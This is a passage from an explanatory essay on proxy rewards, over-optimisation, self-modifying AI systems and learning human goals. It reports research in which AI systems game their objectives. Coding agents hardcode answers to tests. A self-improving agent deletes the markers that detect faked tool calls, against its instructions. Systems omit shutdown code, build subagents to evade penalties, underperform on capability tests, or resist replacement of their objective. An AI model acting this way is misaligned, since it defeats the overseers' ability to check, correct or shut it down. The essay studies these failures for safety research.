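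If the conditions hold, writing a correction in advance doesn't avoid the result, because the theorem applies to V + W′ as well as to V. The correction helps only to the extent that it adds information about U. Marklund and colleagues also proved that even a tiny amount of information can be useful if the system optimises gently enough. Under a mild condition, some proxy at some level of optimisation pressure does better than acting without information. They call this "Goldilocks' Law", but it doesn't specify the right level. They suggest updating the objective as the system acts, which the theorem doesn't cover.

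### Measuring over-optimisation

A designer who wants to know where U will peak for a particular kind of system has to measure it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic attempt with language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as U, because asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive. They then used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels to serve as V.

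They then optimised V in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and V picks one. They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. U followed

U = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

U = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted to the data and the original policy has a U of zero. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and the second at d = exp(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for instance, best-of-n sampling reaches its highest U, 1.25, at 6.25 nats and is back to zero at 25.

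If the proxy score V were just the true score U plus independent, normally distributed noise, U would have kept rising with V. U fell instead, so the noise model must be wrong at high scores. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute β, the coefficient of the term that pulls U down, to extremal error, which arises when optimization reaches extreme scores where the usual relationship between V and U no longer holds.

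U peaked higher with larger reward models, and α and β changed smoothly with reward model size. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed, so the improvement came from a smaller β. More training data also helped, although the proxies learned very little from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The gap between V and U was nearly the same whether the language model being optimised had 1.2 billion or 6 billion parameters, the only two sizes in the main comparison, and U peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The larger model gained less from optimisation because its answers were better to begin with.

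Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using results with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted U for n up to 60,000. This is good evidence that such curves can be extended, though that sixtyfold increase in n raises d by only about 30%. They found no satisfactory formula for V, but designers can measure V directly and subtract it from the predicted U to estimate the gap.

Later work has extended these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model, although a quadratic curve in d fits about as well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. If true rewards follow a bell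 curve, the gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the designer allows. Past a certain point, more optimisation is useless without more data, and ten times as much data supports only about 2.3 more nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of data with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak U, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. The advantage of √log M over log M was clear only for the larger proxies. The researchers located each peak using the true scores, which a designer wouldn't have, and they selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training a policy.

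The benefit of larger reward models is less clear outside such controlled comparisons. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight public reward models on pairs of answers in which one was good and the other exploited a known weakness. The models ranked the good answer higher between 68% and 84% of the time. A model with 20 billion parameters did worse in most categories than models with 3 and 8 billion. The models also differ in their training, so this result doesn't contradict the earlier trend, but it means that a designer can't infer robustness from parameter count.

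### Sudden drops

The gap may not change smoothly when a stronger system discovers a new strategy. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained systems on nine flawed proxies in simulators of traffic, an epidemic and diabetes treatment, and in an Atari game. They varied neural network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In some settings, they also varied the training time, the precision of the system's actions and the quality of its observations.

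For five of the nine proxies, U fell as the networks grew, and for four of these it fell suddenly. In one traffic simulation, smaller networks slowed the other cars slightly so that a car could merge, but networks above a certain size raised average speed by blocking the on-ramp, as in the earlier example. Nothing in the smaller networks' results pointed to this change, and Pan and colleagues concluded that extrapolating visible trends can't catch every case of reward hacking.

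Greater capability didn't always hurt. In the Atari game, V rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and U was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints, so U rose along with V.

Recent results with language models are similarly mixed. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests, and measured the gap between their pass rates on those tests and on hidden tests that combined the same features in realistic ways. Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but even the best didn't eliminate them. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the visible tests. Other gaps may come from genuine failures to make the parts of a program work together, but a correction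 term has to cover those too.

The gap also grew with the size of the task. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation. The worst gap was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000. Giving the agents more steps to improve their programs didn't reliably shrink the gap, and sometimes widened it in the worst cases. So a better model may have a smaller gap on a given task, but a larger one once people trust it with longer tasks.

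*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise found that larger models hacked less but didn't stop. The lowest hacking rate, 11.9%, came from a 32-billion-parameter model trained on clean data with an improved reward. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of such measurements, infers no general effect of scale, because comparisons between models of different sizes also involve differences in training, prompts and tasks. It cites one comparison within a model family, in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited its tests 0.6% of the time and a version with further reinforcement learning did so 13.9% of the time. Further reinforcement learning can therefore change the gap a great deal without a larger model.

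### Predicting a stronger system's gap

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can predict the point at which optimisation becomes harmful, so developers need a firm limit on how far they optimise general-purpose systems. The first claim is too general, since Gao and colleagues did predict how U would change over a range they hadn't yet tested. But they could measure U, and the stronger search exploited the same proxy in much the same way as the weaker one. They thought their formulas might fail once models became capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, which the models in their experiments couldn't do.

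Deliberate exploits now appear in ordinary experiments. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on incomplete tests with three known loopholes. The model's pass rate on these tests rose to 86%, but its pass rate on the complete tests rose to 49% by about step 100 of training and then fell to 12%. Extrapolating from the first 100 steps would have predicted further improvement.

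Beigi and colleagues looked for a better warning by questioning the model during training. They showed it a fixed set of programs that exploited the loopholes, and asked whether each program was correct, whether the tests would accept it and why. Around step 124, the model's answers to all three questions were strong for more than 35% of the programs. Around step 164, it began hacking frequently, exploiting the tests in at least a quarter of its attempts. Among versions of the model that were hacking less than 5% of the time, those that scored low on the questions hacked 5% of the time twenty steps later, while those that scored high hacked 37% of the time.

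This forecasts a change that the model's current behaviour doesn't reveal, but it must be calibrated on known loopholes, and the researchers call the 35% threshold descriptive. The warning also came about 24 steps after performance on the complete tests had peaked. A designer who waited for it would have had time to prevent most of the hacking, but U would already have been falling.

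## Does a correction still work after the system modifies itself?

A self-modifying system can change its own code, its training or the successors it builds, so Isnasene thought its designer would need W′ as a function of capability. Even an accurate function can fail, because the system influences how capable it appears and may leave the correction out of its successors. Successors that keep the correction also keep its mistakes.

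### Capability outside the measurement

In an example with invented numbers, a system has a proxy score V of 10, and the designer deducts 1 at its present capability. An upgrade would raise V to 20, but the designer has correctly predicted that the upgraded system would exploit V more, so the deduction would rise to 8. The score after the deduction would still rise from 9 to 12, so the system rightly upgrades.

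But the system could also build a separate helper to do the same work. If the designer measures only the original system's capability, the deduction stays at 1 and the corrected score is 19.

| Option | V | Deduction applied | Corrected score | Deduction needed | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Upgrade | 20 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| Helper | 20 | 1 | 19 | 8 | 12 |
| Inferior helper | 14 | 1 | 13 | 8 | 6 |

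Choosing the first helper does no harm here, since U is 12 either way. But if only the inferior helper were available, the system would prefer it to the upgrade, and U would fall to 6. The system could also get a corrected score of 19 by upgrading and then deliberately doing badly on the capability test.

The designer could avoid this incentive by attaching the deduction to outcomes, as the shrinkage formula does. An outcome would then carry the same deduction whichever system produced it. But the designer still wouldn't know the right deduction for outcomes that only stronger systems reach.

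*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) describes a similar loophole. An impact measure is a penalty for changing the world too much. Some versions penalise a system for gaining power, which they measure by how well the system could achieve various other goals. In one of Armstrong's grid worlds, a robot is rewarded when any robot reaches a blue button, and penalised if it becomes better able to reach a red one. The short route to the blue button passes close to the red one, so the robot takes a long detour. But if it can build a second robot, it can send that one down the short route without being penalised, because the first robot gets no closer to the red button.

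The trick works only if the first robot gives up some control. If the second robot would obey an order to press the red button, the first robot's power would include that option and the penalty would apply. A system can therefore evade a penalty on what it could do by restricting its own future actions. Armstrong found that building such subagents lets a system become stronger than the penalty was meant to allow, but not weaker. Sometimes the second robot is restricted too. In this version, it can go right up to the red button but must not press it.

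Measuring the combined power of the system and its helpers would require a definition of a helper, which Armstrong considered very tricky. Even a rolling boulder could act as one if the system aimed it well. A commenter considered extending the penalty to subagents, but thought this would give the system a reason to stop people from becoming too good at the measured goals.

### When successors lose the correction

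A correction can change what a system does without giving it any reason to build successors that behave the same way. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, proved this for a correction term with a different purpose. Their system pursues a normal goal, N, unless someone presses a shutdown button, after which it pursues a shutdown goal, S. To keep the system from trying to cause or prevent the press, they add a term to S that depends on the system's earlier action a:

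f(a) = E[N | not pressed, a] − E[S | pressed, a].

If someone presses the button, the expected value of S and the second part of f cancel, which leaves E[N | not pressed, a]. The system therefore expects the same value whether or not anyone presses the button.

Now suppose the system is writing software to control construction machinery. Without shutdown code, the project scores 100 on N but −1,000 on S, because the machinery would keep running after a shutdown. With the code, it scores 99.9 on N and 0 on S. The corrected value is 100 without the code and 99.9 with it, so the system leaves the code out. This happens however small the saving and however large the harm, because f compensates the system for any loss in S. Soares and colleagues noted that Armstrong's own version of the technique avoids this failure but makes systems act as if they had false beliefs.

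Other corrections change the decision rule instead of the objective. A decision rule "tiles" if an agent that uses it has reason to build successors that use it too. In their essay for MIRI, Demski and Garrabrant doubt that quantilizers, which choose at random from the top-scoring fraction of a trusted distribution, would tile. A quantilizer ranks its options by V, and a successor that maximises V may well score higher than one that quantilizes.

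Suppose the trusted distribution contains 100 equally likely programs for a successor, and the five that maximise V outright have the highest scores. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% will install a maximiser half the time, compared with 5% for the trusted distribution. The usual limit on expected harm still holds, but only if the designer's estimate of the trusted distribution's error included the effects of everything these programs would later do. A designer who considered only the quantilizer's own actions would have left those effects out.

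An ordinary maximiser has a better reason to preserve its rule, since a successor that maximises V will usually produce more V. But it must decide whether to trust a successor whose actions it can't predict in detail, a problem theorists call Vingean reflection. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to planning a driving route through an unfamiliar city without planning every step.

Formal models of self-modifying agents run into two opposite problems. An agent that trusts its future self because it trusts the results of its own reasoning is inconsistent, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle. An agent that trusts its future self without a reason can postpone a task forever, always expecting to do it later. The solutions the essay describes cover only limited decision rules, such as satisficing.

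### When successors keep the correction

Suppose W′ is part of the objective, and the system evaluates every modification by V + W′. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when such a system would preserve its objective. They assume that the system optimises perfectly, can make any modification at any time, and knows the consequences. They also assume modification-independence, meaning that neither the utility function nor the system's beliefs about the world depend directly on the modifications it has made. The system receives utility between 0 and 1 at each step and gives less weight to later steps.

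The result depends on how the agent evaluates its future. A "hedonistic" agent evaluates it with whatever utility function it will have then. In the paper's example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, so it does this and no longer needs to win. Similarly, a hedonistic system with a correction term could replace W′ with a huge bonus.

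An "ignorant" agent uses its current utility function but doesn't foresee that a modification will change its later actions. It is indifferent between harmful and harmless modifications, so it may damage itself by accident. A "realistic" agent also uses its current utility function, but it foresees these effects. Everitt and colleagues proved that any modification a realistic agent makes leaves its later actions optimal by its original utility function. The chess player would leave the bug alone, because a version of itself that was always satisfied would win fewer games.

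*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar conclusion for agents that modify themselves only when doing so strictly increases expected value. The later theorem also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily. The theorem doesn't rule out an agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports false wins, since this would change the agent's input and not its utility function.

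A realistic system would therefore preserve W′, even if W′ is mistaken, and would resist a designer's attempt to replace it. It might also stop improving W′. If the system learns by changing its utility function, its current version has a reason to switch learning off, because later versions would pursue a different goal.

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) relaxed the strong assumption of perfect optimisation in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*. They kept unlimited self-modification and modification-independence, assumed that nobody can correct the agent from outside, and looked for the worst case. Their agent may choose an option whose expected value is up to ε below that of the best one available. It also discounts future value by a factor of γ, which is less than 1, for each step of delay.

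A loss of δ that begins at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ when the agent makes its first choice. An agent that tolerates a loss of ε at the start can therefore turn itself into one that loses

min(ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1 / (1 − γ))

at step t. The second term is the most that any agent could earn from then on. If γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.1, this maximum is 100. The possible loss is about 0.3 at step 101, 2 at step 301 and 15 at step 501. By step 689 the agent may lose everything. Tětek and colleagues proved that the worst case can come within a factor of γ of this bound.

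An agent that optimises perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function does much better. If the function is wrong by at most ε at each step, the loss never exceeds 2ε / (1 − γ), however often the agent modifies itself. With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, the loss is at most 2 out of 100 at any step. Small errors in the agent's beliefs about the world, or in its discount rate, don't cause growing losses either.

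So a mistake preserved in W′ need not get worse with self-modification, provided that V + W′ stays close to U in every situation the system could reach. This is hard to satisfy because the errors in V tend to be largest in situations that only stronger systems reach. The more alarming result for imperfect optimisers is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim every such agent would deteriorate this badly. The growth also comes from discounting, because the agent gives little weight to distant losses when it chooses a modification. Knowing that it is imperfect wouldn't necessarily help the agent, because its reasoning about its imperfection would be subject to the same errors.

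### Would an AI want a successor?

These theorems describe agents with an explicit utility function that they can copy. A system produced by machine learning may instead pursue goals that it picked up in training and can't write down. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) argues that such a system would have reason to fear its successors, just as people have reason to fear AI systems more capable than themselves.

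Suppose developers reward an AI for making paper clips, and it learns to value bending metal because bending always earned the reward. It then trains a more capable successor on the same objective. The successor discovers that casting is more efficient, and learns to value casting. It makes more paper clips, so it is an improvement by the original objective. But the first AI values bending, and it must now compete for metal with a more capable AI that values casting.

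The first AI could copy the training objective exactly and still get this result. To copy its own learned goal into a new design, it would first have to find that goal among billions of parameters, a problem that people trying to align AI also face. Exact copies of the whole AI might not help either. If the AI values the metal that it bends itself, each copy would value the metal that it bends, and their goals would compete. A correction would face the same difficulty as the original objective, because training a successor on V + W′ passes on the formula, but the successor may learn to pursue something else.

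Salib expects an AI to stop improving itself once it recognises that a more capable system could have different goals, unless it has already learned to align its successors. The AI will probably gain the easiest of these abilities first. Recognising the danger is easier than self-improvement, which requires advanced machine learning research. Alignment seems harder still, because most ways of building a more capable system would not produce an aligned one. Salib therefore predicts that progress will plateau around human level, "at least if AIs have their way". If alignment turned out to be easier than self-improvement, AIs might not pause, but people would probably solve alignment soon too.

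The argument gives an AI a reason for caution, but the AI would hold back only if the danger outweighed the benefit. If an aligned successor would achieve ten times as much for the AI's goals as the AI could itself, and a misaligned one would achieve nothing, building the successor would raise the expected value as long as the chance of misalignment was below 90%. An AI might also accept small modifications whose effects it could check. Salib acknowledges that competition could push AIs to improve themselves anyway, though he thinks they might coordinate better than people do, perhaps by showing one another their code. People could also build more capable systems without the AIs' consent.

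### Systems that rewrite themselves

In experiments on self-improvement, people usually start the process and choose the target. The theoretical model is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test and kept an archive of earlier versions.

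The system starts with an archive containing a single coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, write and run code. In each round, the system picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent studies the logs of its own attempts at a coding benchmark, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it. The system tests the modified agent and archives it if it can still edit code. Agents with low scores stay in the archive too, because they sometimes lead to better ones. The language model and the procedure for choosing and archiving agents never change.

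After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in a subset of SWE-bench, up from 20% for the first agent. SWE-bench tests agents on problems in existing software projects. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The useful changes included more precise editing tools and making several attempts at each task. When the original agent made all the edits, so that improvements to the agents didn't improve the editing, progress soon slowed.

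The benchmark score is a proxy for coding ability, and here it seems to have been a fairly good one. The best agent from the SWE-bench run had not trained on Polyglot but scored 28.9% on it, about twice the first agent's score. The best agent from the Polyglot run improved less on SWE-bench, from 20% to 24.5%.

The same method failed when Zhang and colleagues gave it a different target. The language model sometimes claimed to have run a test and reported results when it had run nothing. To detect this, the researchers had the program add markers to its records of real tool use. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 2 for avoiding such imitations and using real tools.

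One agent reached a score of 1.67 by making real progress on the problem. Another got a perfect score of 2 after only two modifications in its lineage, but it had removed the code that added the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The model could still invent results, and the detector could not identify them without the markers.

The researchers had hidden the scoring functions from the agents, and reported that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the functions were visible. Hiding them didn't eliminate the cheating, because the agent could still edit the code that produced the evidence. A capability measurement for W′ would have the same weakness if it relied on logs that the system could change.

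Later systems can change more of themselves. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) describes successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine that edit their own editing procedure, or that develop an agent and its evaluator together. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites Hyperagents as an example of the first kind. But the test for accepting a change is still simple. According to *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), such methods accept a rewrite because the model judges it useful or a single overall score improves. Under either test, a change that exploits the score can survive into the next version, and Zhao and colleagues warn that repeated selection can amplify such shortcuts.

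Users of AlphaEvolve, which evolves programs but leaves its own search procedure fixed, often see such exploits. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes a case where the system created a new type of list and redefined what its length meant. A second AI that reviewed each experiment before it began caught many common loopholes, but others emerged during the search. An agent can also pick up exploits without editing its code. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes agents that remember which shortcuts accompanied past success or user satisfaction, and reuse them even when they conflict with the real objective.

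Researchers have begun to look for drift across versions. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes measuring how far a system drifts from its intended goals in each improvement cycle, and raising an alarm when the drift exceeds a threshold learned during calibration. This could catch gradual drift, but a threshold based on early versions may not suit later ones that fail in new ways. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) studies whether an agent still respects the limits of its authorization after edits. Its experiments keep the editor fixed, which makes changes in the agent easier to trace but leaves out the case where the editor changes too.

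*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, stresses the case in which a system revises the procedure that selects its successors. The new procedure may relax the acceptance criteria or allow modifications that the old one excluded, so any guarantee for the old one needs checking again. The survey cites experiments in which alignment changed over a limited series of updates and treats longer series as an open question.

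Designers can also keep the correction outside the part that changes. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), researchers put short statements of values back into an agent's instructions at every iteration, so the agent could not permanently drop them. A separate scorer evaluated the resulting programs on held-out data, and the choice of values affected how well the programs performed. Zhang and colleagues suggest a stronger version, in which an unmodifiable part of the system evaluates the rest and can halt it. Their experiment suggests that designers would have to protect the records this part relies on as well as its code.

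## Can the AI estimate the gap itself?

Isnasene's last suggestion was to leave the calculation of W′ to the AI, which can't work if the AI knows only V. Researchers who have tried this therefore give the AI other evidence, such as the setting in which the designer wrote V, a person's answers and actions, or disagreement among several learned versions of V. Using each kind of evidence requires an assumption about how it relates to U, and if that assumption is wrong, the correction will be wrong too.

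### Treating the written reward as evidence

A designer usually pictures some situations, writes a reward and checks that it leads to good behaviour in them. The reward is therefore good evidence of what she wants in those situations, but poor evidence of what she wants in others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turned this observation into a method. In the paper's example, a robot has to reach a target, preferably by crossing dirt rather than grass. The designer never thinks of lava, so a robot that takes her reward literally may drive into it.

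With inverse reward design, the robot instead works out how likely the designer would have been to write V if her goal were U:

P(V | U, M) = exp(b · E[U | π\_V, M]) / Z(U).

Here M is the environment she had in mind, and π\_V is the behaviour that she expects V to produce there. The number b measures how reliably she picks good rewards. If b is zero she picks at random, and if b is large she almost always picks one of the best. Z(U) is the sum of the numerator over all the rewards she could have written, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible goal:

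P(U | V, M) ∝ P(V | U, M) · P(U),

where P(U) is the robot's prior.

Suppose M contains a dirt route and a grass route of equal length, and the designer could have written a reward that favours either. The robot initially thinks that crossing the grass is equally likely to be worth 2 or −2, compared with 0 for the dirt. V favours the dirt. If b is 1, the designer had an 88% chance of writing V if grass is bad and a 12% chance if it is good, so the robot becomes 88% confident that grass is bad. Suppose the robot also thinks that lava is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10. No route in M crosses lava, so the designer was equally likely to write V whether lava is good or bad, and the robot learns nothing about lava, whatever score V gives it.

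Knowing this doesn't yet protect the robot. Suppose it can cross lava or take a detour that costs 4 points. The two possible values of lava average zero, so a robot that maximises expected U crosses it, just as a system with symmetric errors maximises V. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the robot risk-averse. It samples goals from its updated beliefs and picks the route with the best worst-case score across the sample. The worst case is −10 for the lava and −4 for the detour, so it takes the detour.

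Worst-case planning needs a reference point. Adding a constant to a goal doesn't change which policy maximises it, but it can change which goal in the sample gives the lowest score. For example, if every goal scores one action as zero, the robot will choose that action unless another scores higher under every goal. The average of what the robot would have encountered in the training environment worked best as the reference point. The designer therefore still has to choose a default, as with the reference policies used in training.

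The experiments took place in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The researchers measured how often a robot using inverse reward design entered lava, compared with a robot that took V literally.

In the two simpler versions, the robot's features indicated the terrain type. One version tested for side effects by introducing lava that V didn't penalise. The other tested for reward hacking with two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. V relied on one sensor, but a reward that relied on the other would have worked equally well in training. The cautious robot therefore headed for the target that both sensors recognised.

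In the two harder versions, the robot received 50 numbers describing each square and had no lava detector. The designer valued the target at 1, dirt at 0.1 and grass at −0.2. In one version she fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of these terrains, and in the other she trained a classifier to label every square as one of the three. Inverse reward design had substantially reduced the share of runs that entered lava in the simpler versions, and it did about as well with the linear reward. Both methods did much worse with the classifier, which sometimes labelled lava as the target before the robot could reason about it.

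This approach suits systems that become more capable, because their uncertainty increases when they reach situations the designer didn't consider. But the robot needs accurate information about which situations those are. If the designer claimed to have tested V on maps with lava when she hadn't, the robot would infer from the missing penalty that lava was acceptable. The prior also has to include something close to U, and the likelihood treats the designer's mistakes as random when they may be systematic. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also miss unexpected benefits, such as a pot of gold.

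### Asking the designer

A system can reduce this drawback by asking questions. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the system asks the designer which of a small set of rewards is best. The options can all be flawed, which lets the system learn about preferences that her final reward doesn't reveal.

For example, Alice would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. The reward she writes for her shopping assistant covers only price and stopovers. The assistant still picks the right flight in training, so she never notices that the reward ignores whether a flight is overnight. The assistant then asks her to choose between two rewards that both ignore stopovers. With the first it would pick a $6 overnight flight, and with the second an $8 daytime flight. Alice wouldn't want to use either reward, but by choosing the second she reveals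 that she would pay $2 more to avoid flying overnight.

The system picks the question with the highest expected information gain,

H(answer) − E[H(answer | U)],

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term favours questions whose answers the system can't predict. The second removes questions that Alice would answer almost at random even if the system knew U, because she hardly cares about the difference.

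The tests used a simulated designer, a flight-booking task and a grid world. After as few as five answers, even small questions chosen at random led to better decisions in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design did, and choosing informative questions helped further. In one test, U depended on combinations of features but the system assumed a simple weighted sum, and it became confident while still making poor decisions. Questions about the training environment also can't reveal the value of anything missing from it, such as lava. Mindermann and colleagues hoped to reduce this problem by actively choosing the environments too.

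### Learning how far people underestimate their uncertainty

People's answers may also be wrong in a predictable way, and Armstrong proposed that an AI learn the pattern. In his grid world with the baby and the vases, the robot's penalty for crushing unfamiliar objects was based on people's estimate that they value one in six of them. Suppose that, in hindsight, they value one in three, but their first estimate is one in twelve. They raise it to one in nine after the robot crushes too many things, then settle on one in six after repeated reminders that they underestimate.

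The robot detects that people keep underestimating and raises its estimate directly to one in three. This doubles the expected penalty for crushing an unfamiliar object from about 1.7 points to 3.3, so the best route now crosses one such object instead of two. Armstrong compared this to the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long a project will take even when they try to allow for that tendency. A forecast based on similar past projects avoids much of the error.

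The new information, a record of people's estimates, revisions and regrets, suggests that the true proportion is above one in six. But the three estimates alone are about as consistent with one in four or one in two as with one in three. To choose between these, the robot would need to know how quickly such estimates approach the truth, which it might learn from earlier cases in which people eventually found the right answer.

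Wei Dai's objection concerned errors that leave no such record. Suppose a certain kind of computation is extremely bad, but the designers gave it a value of zero and encoded no uncertainty about this. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by how well it predicts the evidence, so the hypothesis that the computation is bad starts at zero and stays there whatever people later say or do. Dai asked whether the AI would have a separate "meta-prior" that allowed for such mistakes. If it did, somebody would have to specify that too, and could leave something out.

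Armstrong's robot avoids this problem because it already knows which number people are getting wrong. He acknowledged that the general case is harder. For instance, the idea that human value is fragile is fairly recent, and before anyone thought of it, people had no estimate of that fragility, not even a wrong one. To cover every such case, he wrote, an AI would need "some sort of maximal model" that could contain all human uncertainty.

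In a comment on Armstrong's post, Charlie Steiner pointed out another difficulty with adding more models. The model that best predicts a person may be a microscopic description of the body that doesn't include goals. Steiner concluded that an AI should judge models of people by more than their predictions, though the other criteria were still undefined.

### Why behaviour doesn't reveal the goal

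Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general limit on inferring what a person wants from their behaviour. Behaviour depends on what the person wants, U, and on the planner, p, which is how they turn their wants into actions, including all their mistakes. So p(U) = π, where π is the person's policy, meaning what they would do in any situation. Even a system that knows π perfectly can't work out U from π alone, because for every possible U, some planner turns it into π. All of these pairs of p and U predict exactly the same behaviour as the true pair.

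| What the person wants | How the person plans |
|---|---|
| Nothing, since every outcome scores zero | Follows π regardless of the goal |
| To do exactly what they do | Always picks the best immediate action |
| To avoid doing exactly what they do | Always picks the worst immediate action |
| −U, the opposite of the true goal | Like the true planner, but reverses the goal first |

When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that produces π takes at least about as long to describe as π itself. The first three pairs in the table need only a description of π and a few more lines, so they are about as simple as possible. The fourth is about as simple as the true pair, because it only adds two minus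 signs. A system that considered U and −U equally likely would expect every outcome to be worth zero.

They also argued, without a proof, that the true pair is more complex than the first three. It has to specify the strength of every human bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. If so, a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answers. These results assume a programming language that can express operations such as reversing a goal in little code, as ordinary languages can.

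The system can't rely on a cautious policy either. For any policy it chooses, there is a possible goal U under which that policy falls short of the best one by at least half the largest shortfall that any policy could have under any goal.

The solution is to assume something about people that their behaviour can't establish, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. A common one is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often. This rules out −U, but it leads the system to misread systematic mistakes. If someone wants to stop smoking and keeps failing, the system will infer that they want to smoke. Other researchers model particular biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, but this helps only with the biases they include.

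Inverse reward design makes a normative assumption when it sets b above zero. If b were negative, designers would tend to write rewards that defeated their own purposes, and the same V would be evidence for −U.

Information about how people think could also help. Suppose Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want to win the money and believe her cards are better, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, from his confidence, that his cards are better. If we could see that she had estimated her chances from the cards and called because they were above 50%, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But someone would first have to work out which activity in her brain represents the cards and which represents Bob, and that requires assumptions too.

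### Learning a goal by helping someone

In an assistance game, a person and an AI assistant share a goal that only the person knows, and the assistant infers it from what the person does. To do this, the assistant needs a model of the person. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that what an action reveals depends on the person's entire policy, because the assistant has to consider how the person would have acted if they had wanted something else.

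Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ in *AssistanceZero*. A person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. Each correct change to the building earns a point and each incorrect one loses a point. If the assistant thinks a block is right with probability p, placing it is worth 2p − 1 points on average, so the assistant has reason to wait until p is above one half.

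A standard reinforcement learning method mostly learned to do nothing, because early in training almost every block it placed was wrong. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search algorithm uses these predictions to plan. With a simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best version of the standard method, and reduced the person's building actions from 200 to 158.

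The researchers compared eight models of how people build. Two were based on the assumption that people act almost optimally. These predicted real actions badly and finished at least 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. Models that imitated recorded players predicted individual actions well but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. A model that combined imitation with planning worked best. It was built using only 18 recorded sessions with five people, and it finished 44% of a house in five minutes, close to the human figure.

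The identifiability problem didn't arise in the recordings because the researchers had assigned the goals. Each player saw the intended house as a transparent blueprint, so the researchers knew U and only had to learn the planner. No such blueprint exists for everything people want from an AI system, so the same procedure wouldn't work for U as a whole. It could still reveal how people pursue simple goals, if they pursue their own goals much as they pursue assigned ones.

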